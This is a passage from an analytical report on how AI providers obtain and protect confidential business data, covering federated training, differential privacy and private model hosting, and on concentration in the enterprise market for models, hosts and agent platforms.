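Consumers are a large source of real conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and it keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years. OpenAI trains on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Business plans exclude customer data from training by default, but if a sales engineer pastes part of a bid into a personal account, the personal terms apply to that text.

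Coding tools get more useful feedback because programmers act on the answers immediately. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from users for each round of training, and tests the new version for serious setbacks before releasing it. The modest gains in Cursor's live test came from continual practice with real people, which a simulated office can't fully provide.

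Even real feedback is hard to interpret. Arjun Karanam, a founder of the startup Trajectory, says in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* that programmers tend to accept whatever an agent writes and discover several changes later that it broke something. He therefore trusts edits, undone changes and repeated attempts more than thumbs-up buttons. A provider that learns only from users who agree to share their data also risks an unrepresentative sample, since many people will share a covering letter or a hobby project but few will share the negotiations over a €40 million order.

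### Counting what customers do

A provider can learn what customers want without training on their text. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and has a model describe each group without private details. It drops groups with too few users. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

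That result shows that the summaries are accurate, but not that they lead to better models, and there is less public evidence of gains from this source than from the others. The summaries are mainly useful for deciding where to spend money. If they show that many companies use agents for tenders, the provider knows which experts to hire and what kind of office to simulate.

When contracts rule out training on customers' data, Karanam suggests that developers measure the statistical pattern of the data, generate artificial examples that match it, and train on those. For example, a developer might find that a third of requests come from railways and that most run to several hundred pages, then generate thousands of artificial requests with the same pattern. Measuring the pattern still uses customer data, so a contract that forbids using it to "develop or improve" a service could rule this out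 too. Unusual requests are also difficult to handle. If only one maker has sold to an Arctic airport, the model can't learn from that case if it is left out, but copying it closely may reveal the customer. Karanam's company sells tools for this kind of learning, so he has an interest in finding a way around the restriction.

### Federated training

Companies can also train a model together without putting their data in one place. In federated training, each company receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own machines, and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator averages the changes and sends everyone the new version:

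θ_new = θ + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here θ stands for the current weights, Δ₁ for the change from the first company, and n₁ for the number of examples that company used. Suppose one weight is 0.50. Training on Firm A's 100 bids raises it by 0.04, and training on Firm B's 300 bids lowers it by 0.02. The weighted average change is (100 × 0.04 − 300 × 0.02) / 400 = −0.005, so the new weight is 0.495.

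An attacker who sees one company's update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding the separate updates. Companies A and B agree on a random number, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. The coordinator sees two meaningless figures, but when it adds them, the random number cancels and leaves the sum of the real updates.

Ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, tried federated training between 2019 and 2022 in a European project called MELLODDY. Their model was meant to predict how molecules would behave in laboratory tests, and together they had more than 2.6 billion measurements. They trained the model's main layers jointly, but each company kept its own final layers so that its rivals did not learn which tests it ran. The shared model was about 4 percent better at sorting active molecules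 from inactive ones and 10 percent better at making confident predictions for new kinds of molecule. *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes* (2025) describes this as an industrial-scale success, though the gains were small for a three-year project.

Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes a successor that has done better, in which AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the shape of proteins and how drug molecules attach to them. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 include an approved or experimental drug. The five companies had 20,167 private structures, enough to roughly triple the relevant data.

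They tested the joint model on 1,056 private structures kept out of training. The share of drug molecules it placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 percent, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact between protein and drug rose from 35.6 to 52.1 percent, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The joint model beat the best public model by 10 or 11 percentage points, and also beat every version trained on a single company's data. Apheris, the Berlin company that sells the system, reported these figures itself. Four drug companies have since begun a second project, on how tightly molecules bind to proteins, which suggests that they found the first one worthwhile.

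According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, drug companies support OpenFold partly because they did not want to depend on Google, which developed the leading protein model, AlphaFold. Apheris coordinates the training, but the members own the weights. Competitors with valuable secrets have therefore pooled their learning in one model without giving it to a large AI provider.

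Twenty truck makers could afford the computing. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company needs 16 high-end chips for nearly a month. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost each company about $35,000 (16 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $3). Organising the work is harder. Before training, the drug companies had to convert years of records to a common format without seeing each other's, and every company's security department had to approve the software. During training, each round had to wait for the slowest member, and a delay of 24 seconds per round adds up to more than three hours over 500 rounds.

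Federated training also requires a model that the members are allowed to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights closely and are unlikely to send them to twenty factories. They could run copies on sealed processors in their customers' clouds, but using an open-weight model would be much simpler. This way of learning from confidential data therefore favours groups of customers over the leading providers.

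### What differential privacy adds and costs

Even if no raw data leaves a company, the finished model may repeat an unusual record. Differential privacy limits this risk with a mathematical guarantee. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one firm's data, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one firm's data can change the chance of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a rival thinks Firm A's delivery time is equally likely to be 14 or 20 weeks. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, seeing the result can raise the rival's confidence in the right answer from 50 to at most 73 percent. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 52 percent.

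Developers get this protection by limiting each contribution and adding random noise, and the noise costs accuracy. In the simple case of publishing an average of n firms' figures, the typical error from the noise is

range / (n × ε)

If delivery times can range from 0 to 30 weeks and ε is 1, the average for twenty truck makers will typically be off by 30 / 20 = 1.5 weeks. For 2,000 firms, the error would be about two and a half hours. Differential privacy therefore works well for a consumer product with millions of users but badly for an industry with twenty firms that each want everything they contribute protected.

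Training a language model with differential privacy also makes it less capable. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small model trained this way from the start. By Google's comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applies to each passage of about a thousand tokens, so it would not fully protect a secret that appears in hundreds of a firm's documents.

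### How far a general model gets without a firm's history

General models already do many professional tasks well without having worked for the firm that needs them done. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare the model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 70.9 percent of comparisons in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 did so in 83 percent in March 2026.

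Each GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the files it needs, which office work often lacks. In January 2026 Mercor published APEX-Agents, a test in which agents must find what they need among the files of imitation projects built by bankers, consultants and lawyers. The best model at the time completed 24 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. Much stronger models have come out since, and the two tests differ in other ways, but finding the right information is a large part of office work.

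Experience of a particular workplace helps with that. Karanam compares today's models to the mathematician Terence Tao on the first day at an accounting firm, brilliant but probably not yet its best accountant. Continual Learning Bench, a 2026 test, tries to measure what the following days are worth. It runs each system twice through a series of related tasks, once with its memory of the earlier tasks and once without:

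gain = score with memory − score without memory

This separates learning from general ability, since a more capable model would score higher in both runs. The best systems scored about 25 percent on the test's normalised scale when it launched, as its creator, Parth Asawa, discusses in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026). Leaving earlier work in the model's context did better than purpose-built memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much for a third of the gain. Some models also had trouble revising what they had learned about a database's layout, even after researchers changed it and told them so. The test does not use any company's private records, so it measures how well agents learn from experience in general.

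A small amount of private data can be enough to improve a model. Apheris trained OpenFold3 on ten structures of one human protein. Before the training, the model placed a drug molecule badly. Afterwards, it placed the molecule correctly and improved on seventeen other structures it had not seen. The run took twenty hours on one chip and cost less than $100. This is a seller's demonstration on a single protein, but it shows why a company might get a lot from its own data without pooling it with other companies' data.

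Most of this evidence concerns context the customer supplies when using the agent or training its own copy. Private context can therefore be very valuable to its owner even if the provider has little need to train on it.

### What only real work provides

The substitutes for customer data are weakest where knowledge comes from measurement. No expert could have written down the drug companies' 20,167 structures from memory, because each one took an experiment to determine. A truck maker's equivalent might be ten years of records of how pumps fail in extreme cold. A simulated workplace can include a pump failure only if somebody already knows how often it happens and why.

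Long projects are difficult for a similar reason. A manufacturer that signs a contract may not know for two years whether the price covered its costs. A simulation can run through those two years in an hour, but its designers have to decide which suppliers go bankrupt and which buyers change their minds. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer jobs, feedback from real use will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

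Rare cases and tacit judgement are easier to buy. A provider can look for a retired engineer who once sold a truck to an Arctic airport, though one such case may cost more than a hundred ordinary ones. An expert who can't explain why one bid feels safer than another can still rank the two, and a model can learn from thousands of such rankings. But the model learns the judgement of people willing to do this work, who may not be the people winning orders now.

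Anthropic and OpenAI still want more data from finance, biotech and energy companies that are wary of sharing it, so secrecy may hold back general models in those industries. Secrecy has had much less effect in software, where public code is plentiful, a computer can check many of the answers, and the providers' own engineers are among the heaviest users.

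## Whether companies can afford separate models, and what they buy now

A truck maker that doubts its provider's promises can pay for more separation. It has five main options, from a model it shares with every other customer to one that runs in its own building.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Who outside the firm handles readable text | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model under standard terms | Keeps bids out of training and away from other customers, if the provider keeps its promise | The provider | A price per token |
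| The same model through a cloud tenant | Usually keeps bids away from the model's developer as well | The cloud company | A price per token, plus set-up and storage |
| Fine-tuned copy | Keeps the lessons from the firm's bids in weights that no other customer uses | The provider or cloud company | Training, and perhaps machines reserved for one customer |
| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Sends the developer nothing, and lets the firm take the same model to another host | The host | Usually a low price per token, but often a weaker model |
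| Open-weight model on the firm's own servers | Keeps bids away from every outside company | Nobody | Machines, electricity and staff, whether busy or not |

A fine-tuned copy of a model isn't always safer than a cloud tenant, since OpenAI, for example, excludes fine-tuning from zero data retention. A company's own servers are only as secure as its staff can make them. Friedman writes that downloading weights is easy, but that few companies have the staff to run a secure and reliable service with them.

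### Why a private copy is expensive to run

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. For a single answer, fetching takes far longer than calculating. But once the chips have fetched the weights, they can use them for the next token of hundreds of other answers too. Engineers call this batching, and it works only when all the answers use the same weights.

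Patel estimates that the chips running DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, need to write more than 2,400 answers at once to be fully busy. With fewer answers, each has to bear a larger share of the fetching. If a token costs 1 unit of computing on fully busy chips, then with B answers at once (up to 2,400) it costs about

2,400 / B

A company with 240 answers under way at any moment therefore uses ten times as much computing per token as a busy shared service. For a lone user, the formula gives a multiple of 2,400, which is too high because DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. A single answer needs only about an eighteenth of the fetching, which lowers the multiple to roughly 130. This is consistent with Patel's estimate of 100 or more.

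The penalty is smaller for some of an agent's work. A model reads a request many tokens at a time, so a thousand-page specification can keep the chips busy by itself. The chips must also fetch each answer's own context, which is work they can't spread over other customers. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study by a marketplace for AI models, the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens. Bid agents would do a lot of this kind of reading.

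Companies may be able to afford private copies. A server with eight high-end chips can hold DeepSeek V3. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, it costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year running continuously. Suppose one such server could handle the bids of all twenty truck makers. Each would pay about $10,500 a year to share it, compared with about $210,000 for a private server that would sit idle 95 percent of the time.

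In a September survey, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 percent of the companies running AI in production said the chips they use sit idle at least half the time. Idling that much at least doubles the cost of each useful hour.

Whether a private server is worth $210,000 a year depends on how much the maker trusts isolation. In the earlier example, a leak would cost €30 million, and isolation reduced its chance to 1 percent over five years. Removing the remaining risk is worth €0.3 million, but the server would cost about €1 million over those five years, treating a dollar as equal to a euro. A maker that thought isolation was equally likely to work or to do nothing would put the risk at 4.5 percent. Removing it would then be worth €1.35 million, so the server might pay for itself.

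That sum leaves out the salaries of the people who run the server and the difference in quality. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell the weights of their best models, so the maker can't run those models on its own server. If the shared provider's better agent is worth €2 million to the maker, as in the same example, giving it up costs more than the server does.

### How adapters reduce the cost

If each customer has an adapter instead of a full copy of the model, the chips fetch the base model's weights once for all customers and apply each customer's small set of extra weights only to that customer's answers.

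Suppose each of the twenty makers has 120 answers under way, 2,400 in total. With twenty fully separate copies, each copy works on only 120 answers, so each token takes 20 times as much computing as on busy chips. With one base model and twenty adapters, all 2,400 answers share each fetch of the base model's weights. If each adapter is a thousandth the size of the base model, the twenty together add 2 percent to the weights the chips fetch.

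The saving depends on running the makers' work on the same machines at the same time, which the most cautious customers want to avoid. Adapters keep a firm's lessons out of a shared model, but the firm still relies on its host's software to keep its prices separate from its rivals'.

Patel expects private weights to favour large organisations if learning about a company requires changing the whole model, but much less so if the lessons fit in an adapter. The tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues are mildly encouraging for small firms, since most of the improvement came from text in the context, which needs no private weights.

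A large bank or software company with thousands of agents can keep a private copy of a model in steady use, so it can afford full separation wherever an open-weight model is good enough. A mid-sized truck maker could probably afford a private model for pricing, its most sensitive work, and use a shared one for the rest. A small firm will usually have to settle for stored notes, an adapter or standard terms.

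Few companies adapt models. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on a survey of American companies, reports that 10 percent of AI developers further trained a model in 2026, up from 6 percent in 2025. Of the developers that did, 91 percent relied on outside partners, who may also work for those developers' competitors.

The research firm Forrester predicts that private models will account for 70 percent of AI revenue within five years, because people will trust their bank's own AI with their account but won't trust a public one. But many of these private models are public models connected to a company's data, and Forrester says OpenAI and Anthropic might end up hosting them. So the prediction could come true even if a few developers still supply nearly all the capability.

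### Three providers take most of the money

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of American companies' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let a company's own software call a model. Open-weight models accounted for 11 percent of usage, down from 19 percent a year earlier. Menlo surveyed about 500 decision-makers at companies already using AI and combined their answers with a model of the market. Friedman warns that this method approximates spending and may undercount models that companies run privately.

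A newer estimate, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), shows more concentration.

| Provider | Share of API spending, 2025 (%) | Share of API spending, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 31 |
| Google | 21 | 9 |
| **All three** | **88** | **95** |
| **Points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index** | **2,770** | **4,067** |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures may overstate Anthropic's lead. The combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is less doubtful, because a bias towards Anthropic would mostly lower the shares reported for the other two.

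Another investor's survey puts a different company first. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* asked 100 technology chiefs at very large companies and gave OpenAI about 56 percent of spending. Its publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the same technology chiefs expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each. Those shares would give an index of at least

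53² + 18² + 18² = 3,457

The two investors disagree about who is winning, but both describe a market far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

The lead can also change hands quickly. In August, OpenAI was regaining ground among American companies, according to payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says that the strongest models get most of the money but that no company's lead is permanent (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

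### How much work open-weight models do

Menlo's new survey also reversed the decline in open-weight models. Their share of American companies' tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. The explanation is price. 岳 gives averages of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, and the figures agree with each other:

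(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 4.2 percent

Other sources suggest that the use of open-weight models grew faster after the summer. Databricks, a data company, publishes an index of the traffic its customers send through its Unity Gateway software. Open-weight models' share of the tokens in that traffic rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). The data covers more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in late November, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

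OpenRouter and Databricks both sell software that makes it easy to switch between models, so their customers are more likely than most to try cheap ones. Menlo's survey probably better reflects the average American company, though it ended in September, before much of the growth. None of the three represents the most secretive firms well, since those firms may run downloaded models on their own servers.

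The choice among open-weight models is no wider than the choice among closed ones. Chinese models take 89 percent of American companies' spending on open-weight models, by Menlo's estimate. Moonshot's Kimi alone has 61 percent, followed by DeepSeek with 15, Zhipu's GLM with 11, Meta's Llama with 7 and Alibaba's Qwen with 3. The index for this part of the market is at least

61² + 15² + 11² + 7² + 3² = 4,125

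which is slightly higher than for the API market as a whole. Moonshot has less power over its customers than Anthropic does, however, because many competing hosts can run Kimi.

### Buying from several suppliers

Many companies use more than one provider. In a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies cited by Andreessen Horowitz, around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 percent must have used both. Airbnb uses thirteen models from several developers, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

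If all twenty truck makers buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, each maker shares both providers with every rival, even though this could look like the divided market that Nadella expects. A firm that feared leaks would probably want fewer suppliers, for the reason Clemons and Hitt give.

High adoption also limits how many firms can be avoiding their rivals' providers. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 companies on the panel use OpenAI, and the 1,000 companies form 500 pairs of competitors. Even if each of the 150 companies that don't use OpenAI is paired with one that does, both companies use it in the other 350 pairs, which is 70 percent of the total.

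The result depends heavily on the survey. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* (2026) reports a March survey of about 500 companies in which only 56 percent used OpenAI and planned to continue. By the same arithmetic, as few as 12 percent of competing pairs might both use it. A company may also use OpenAI for marketing copy without trusting it with a price list. Still, large companies in the same industry rarely used the same underwriter, and these figures give no evidence that they avoid sharing an AI provider to a similar degree.

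Companies rarely move all their work from one provider to another. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Companies that use several models seem mostly to have added suppliers rather than replaced them.

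### Price, customisation or secrecy

In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, led by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report attributes this adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the leading American models. Its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

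The chairs don't list secrecy among the main reasons, but they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, so they had little reason to mention how such models might protect a company's data. Buyers' own answers are better evidence.

Price is the best-supported motive. In VentureBeat's survey, 23 percent of companies named the cost of tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure in September, up from 11 percent in August. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised Qwen as fast and cheap. Lower prices matter more now that open models are better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was only three points behind the leading closed model on a standard index, at 60 percent of the price.

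Customisation matters to companies such as Cursor, which built its coding agent on a Chinese model. But it can't explain most of the growth if only a tenth of AI developers do any further training.

Secrecy seems to be a real but smaller motive. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), an executive at the software company SmartBear gives the risk that an AI provider might build a competing product as one reason for testing open models. Kulp adds that open models are more popular in highly regulated industries. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) mentions price, fine-tuning, and assurance that a company's data won't help train a competitor's product as motives.

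But worry about data can lead companies to the large closed providers. More than a third of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey preferred closed models, and The Decoder lists data security among their reasons, along with faster improvement and a shortage of skilled staff. These buyers apparently trust OpenAI or Anthropic to protect their data better than they could themselves.

The evidence that seems to best support a demand for secrecy is a 2024 Menlo survey of why companies had switched models, quoted in Willison (2024). Security and safety was the top reason at 46 percent, just ahead of price at 44 percent and performance at 42 percent. However, "security and safety" could cover harmful answers and hackers as well as leaks to a competitor, and a company that switches models may still choose one that a rival uses.

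A firm that wanted an open-weight model mainly for secrecy would run it on its own servers or with one trusted host. It would have little reason to use a marketplace such as OpenRouter, where several hosts may compete to serve the same model. The rapid growth of open-weight models there seems to reflect a search for cheaper tokens. In VentureBeat's survey, 27 percent of those who answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, so they are unlikely to have chosen those models to protect their secrets.

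Companies that switch to a Chinese model to save money may become newly dependent on its developer and on Beijing. The House committees warn that new licences require some big business users to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and they cite reports that Beijing has considered withholding its best models from foreign users. A truck maker could keep using the version it had downloaded but might not get the next one. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron models and one from the startup Thinking Machines that companies can customise deeply, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

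### Developers, hosts and agent software

Different companies may develop a model, host it and sell the agent built on it, and each of these markets has its own leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI lead among developers, but VentureBeat found that 68 percent of companies used Google's cloud or its Gemini models in production, while 41 percent used OpenAI. Google can earn money from hosting even where its own models lose market share.

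Hosting looks more open to newcomers than model development does. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. In Ramp's records, the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open models also rose, from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to Fortune. But the number of hosts doesn't show how evenly business is spread among them, and the three largest cloud companies still receive about 61 percent of all spending on cloud infrastructure.

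Agent software has different leaders again. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 companies that named their main platform for building and coordinating agents. OpenAI had 33 percent, Google 24 and Anthropic only 11, even though Menlo puts Anthropic far ahead in API spending. These three alone give an index of

33² + 24² + 11² = 1,786

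and the remaining platforms would probably push it past 1,800. The sample is small, and it counts a large bank and a modest manufacturer equally, but this market appears to be much less concentrated than the supply of models.

Departments differ in which suppliers they buy finished AI applications from. Menlo estimates that companies spent $34 billion on AI coding, $24 billion of it on the AI providers' own coding agents. Established software companies took 91 percent of AI spending in IT departments and 68 percent in human resources. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) credits those shares to ServiceNow and Workday alone, but Menlo's summary assigns them to established companies as a group. SaaStr argues that these companies win where they already run the customer's daily work, so an agent for truck bids might most easily come from the company that supplies the order system.

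Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) and found that Microsoft's Copilot was the most widely adopted AI product at large companies. A truck maker that chose Copilot could get both its software and hosting from Microsoft while using an Anthropic model to write its bids. Its closest rival might buy a startup's agent, run it on Amazon's cloud and still depend on the same model.
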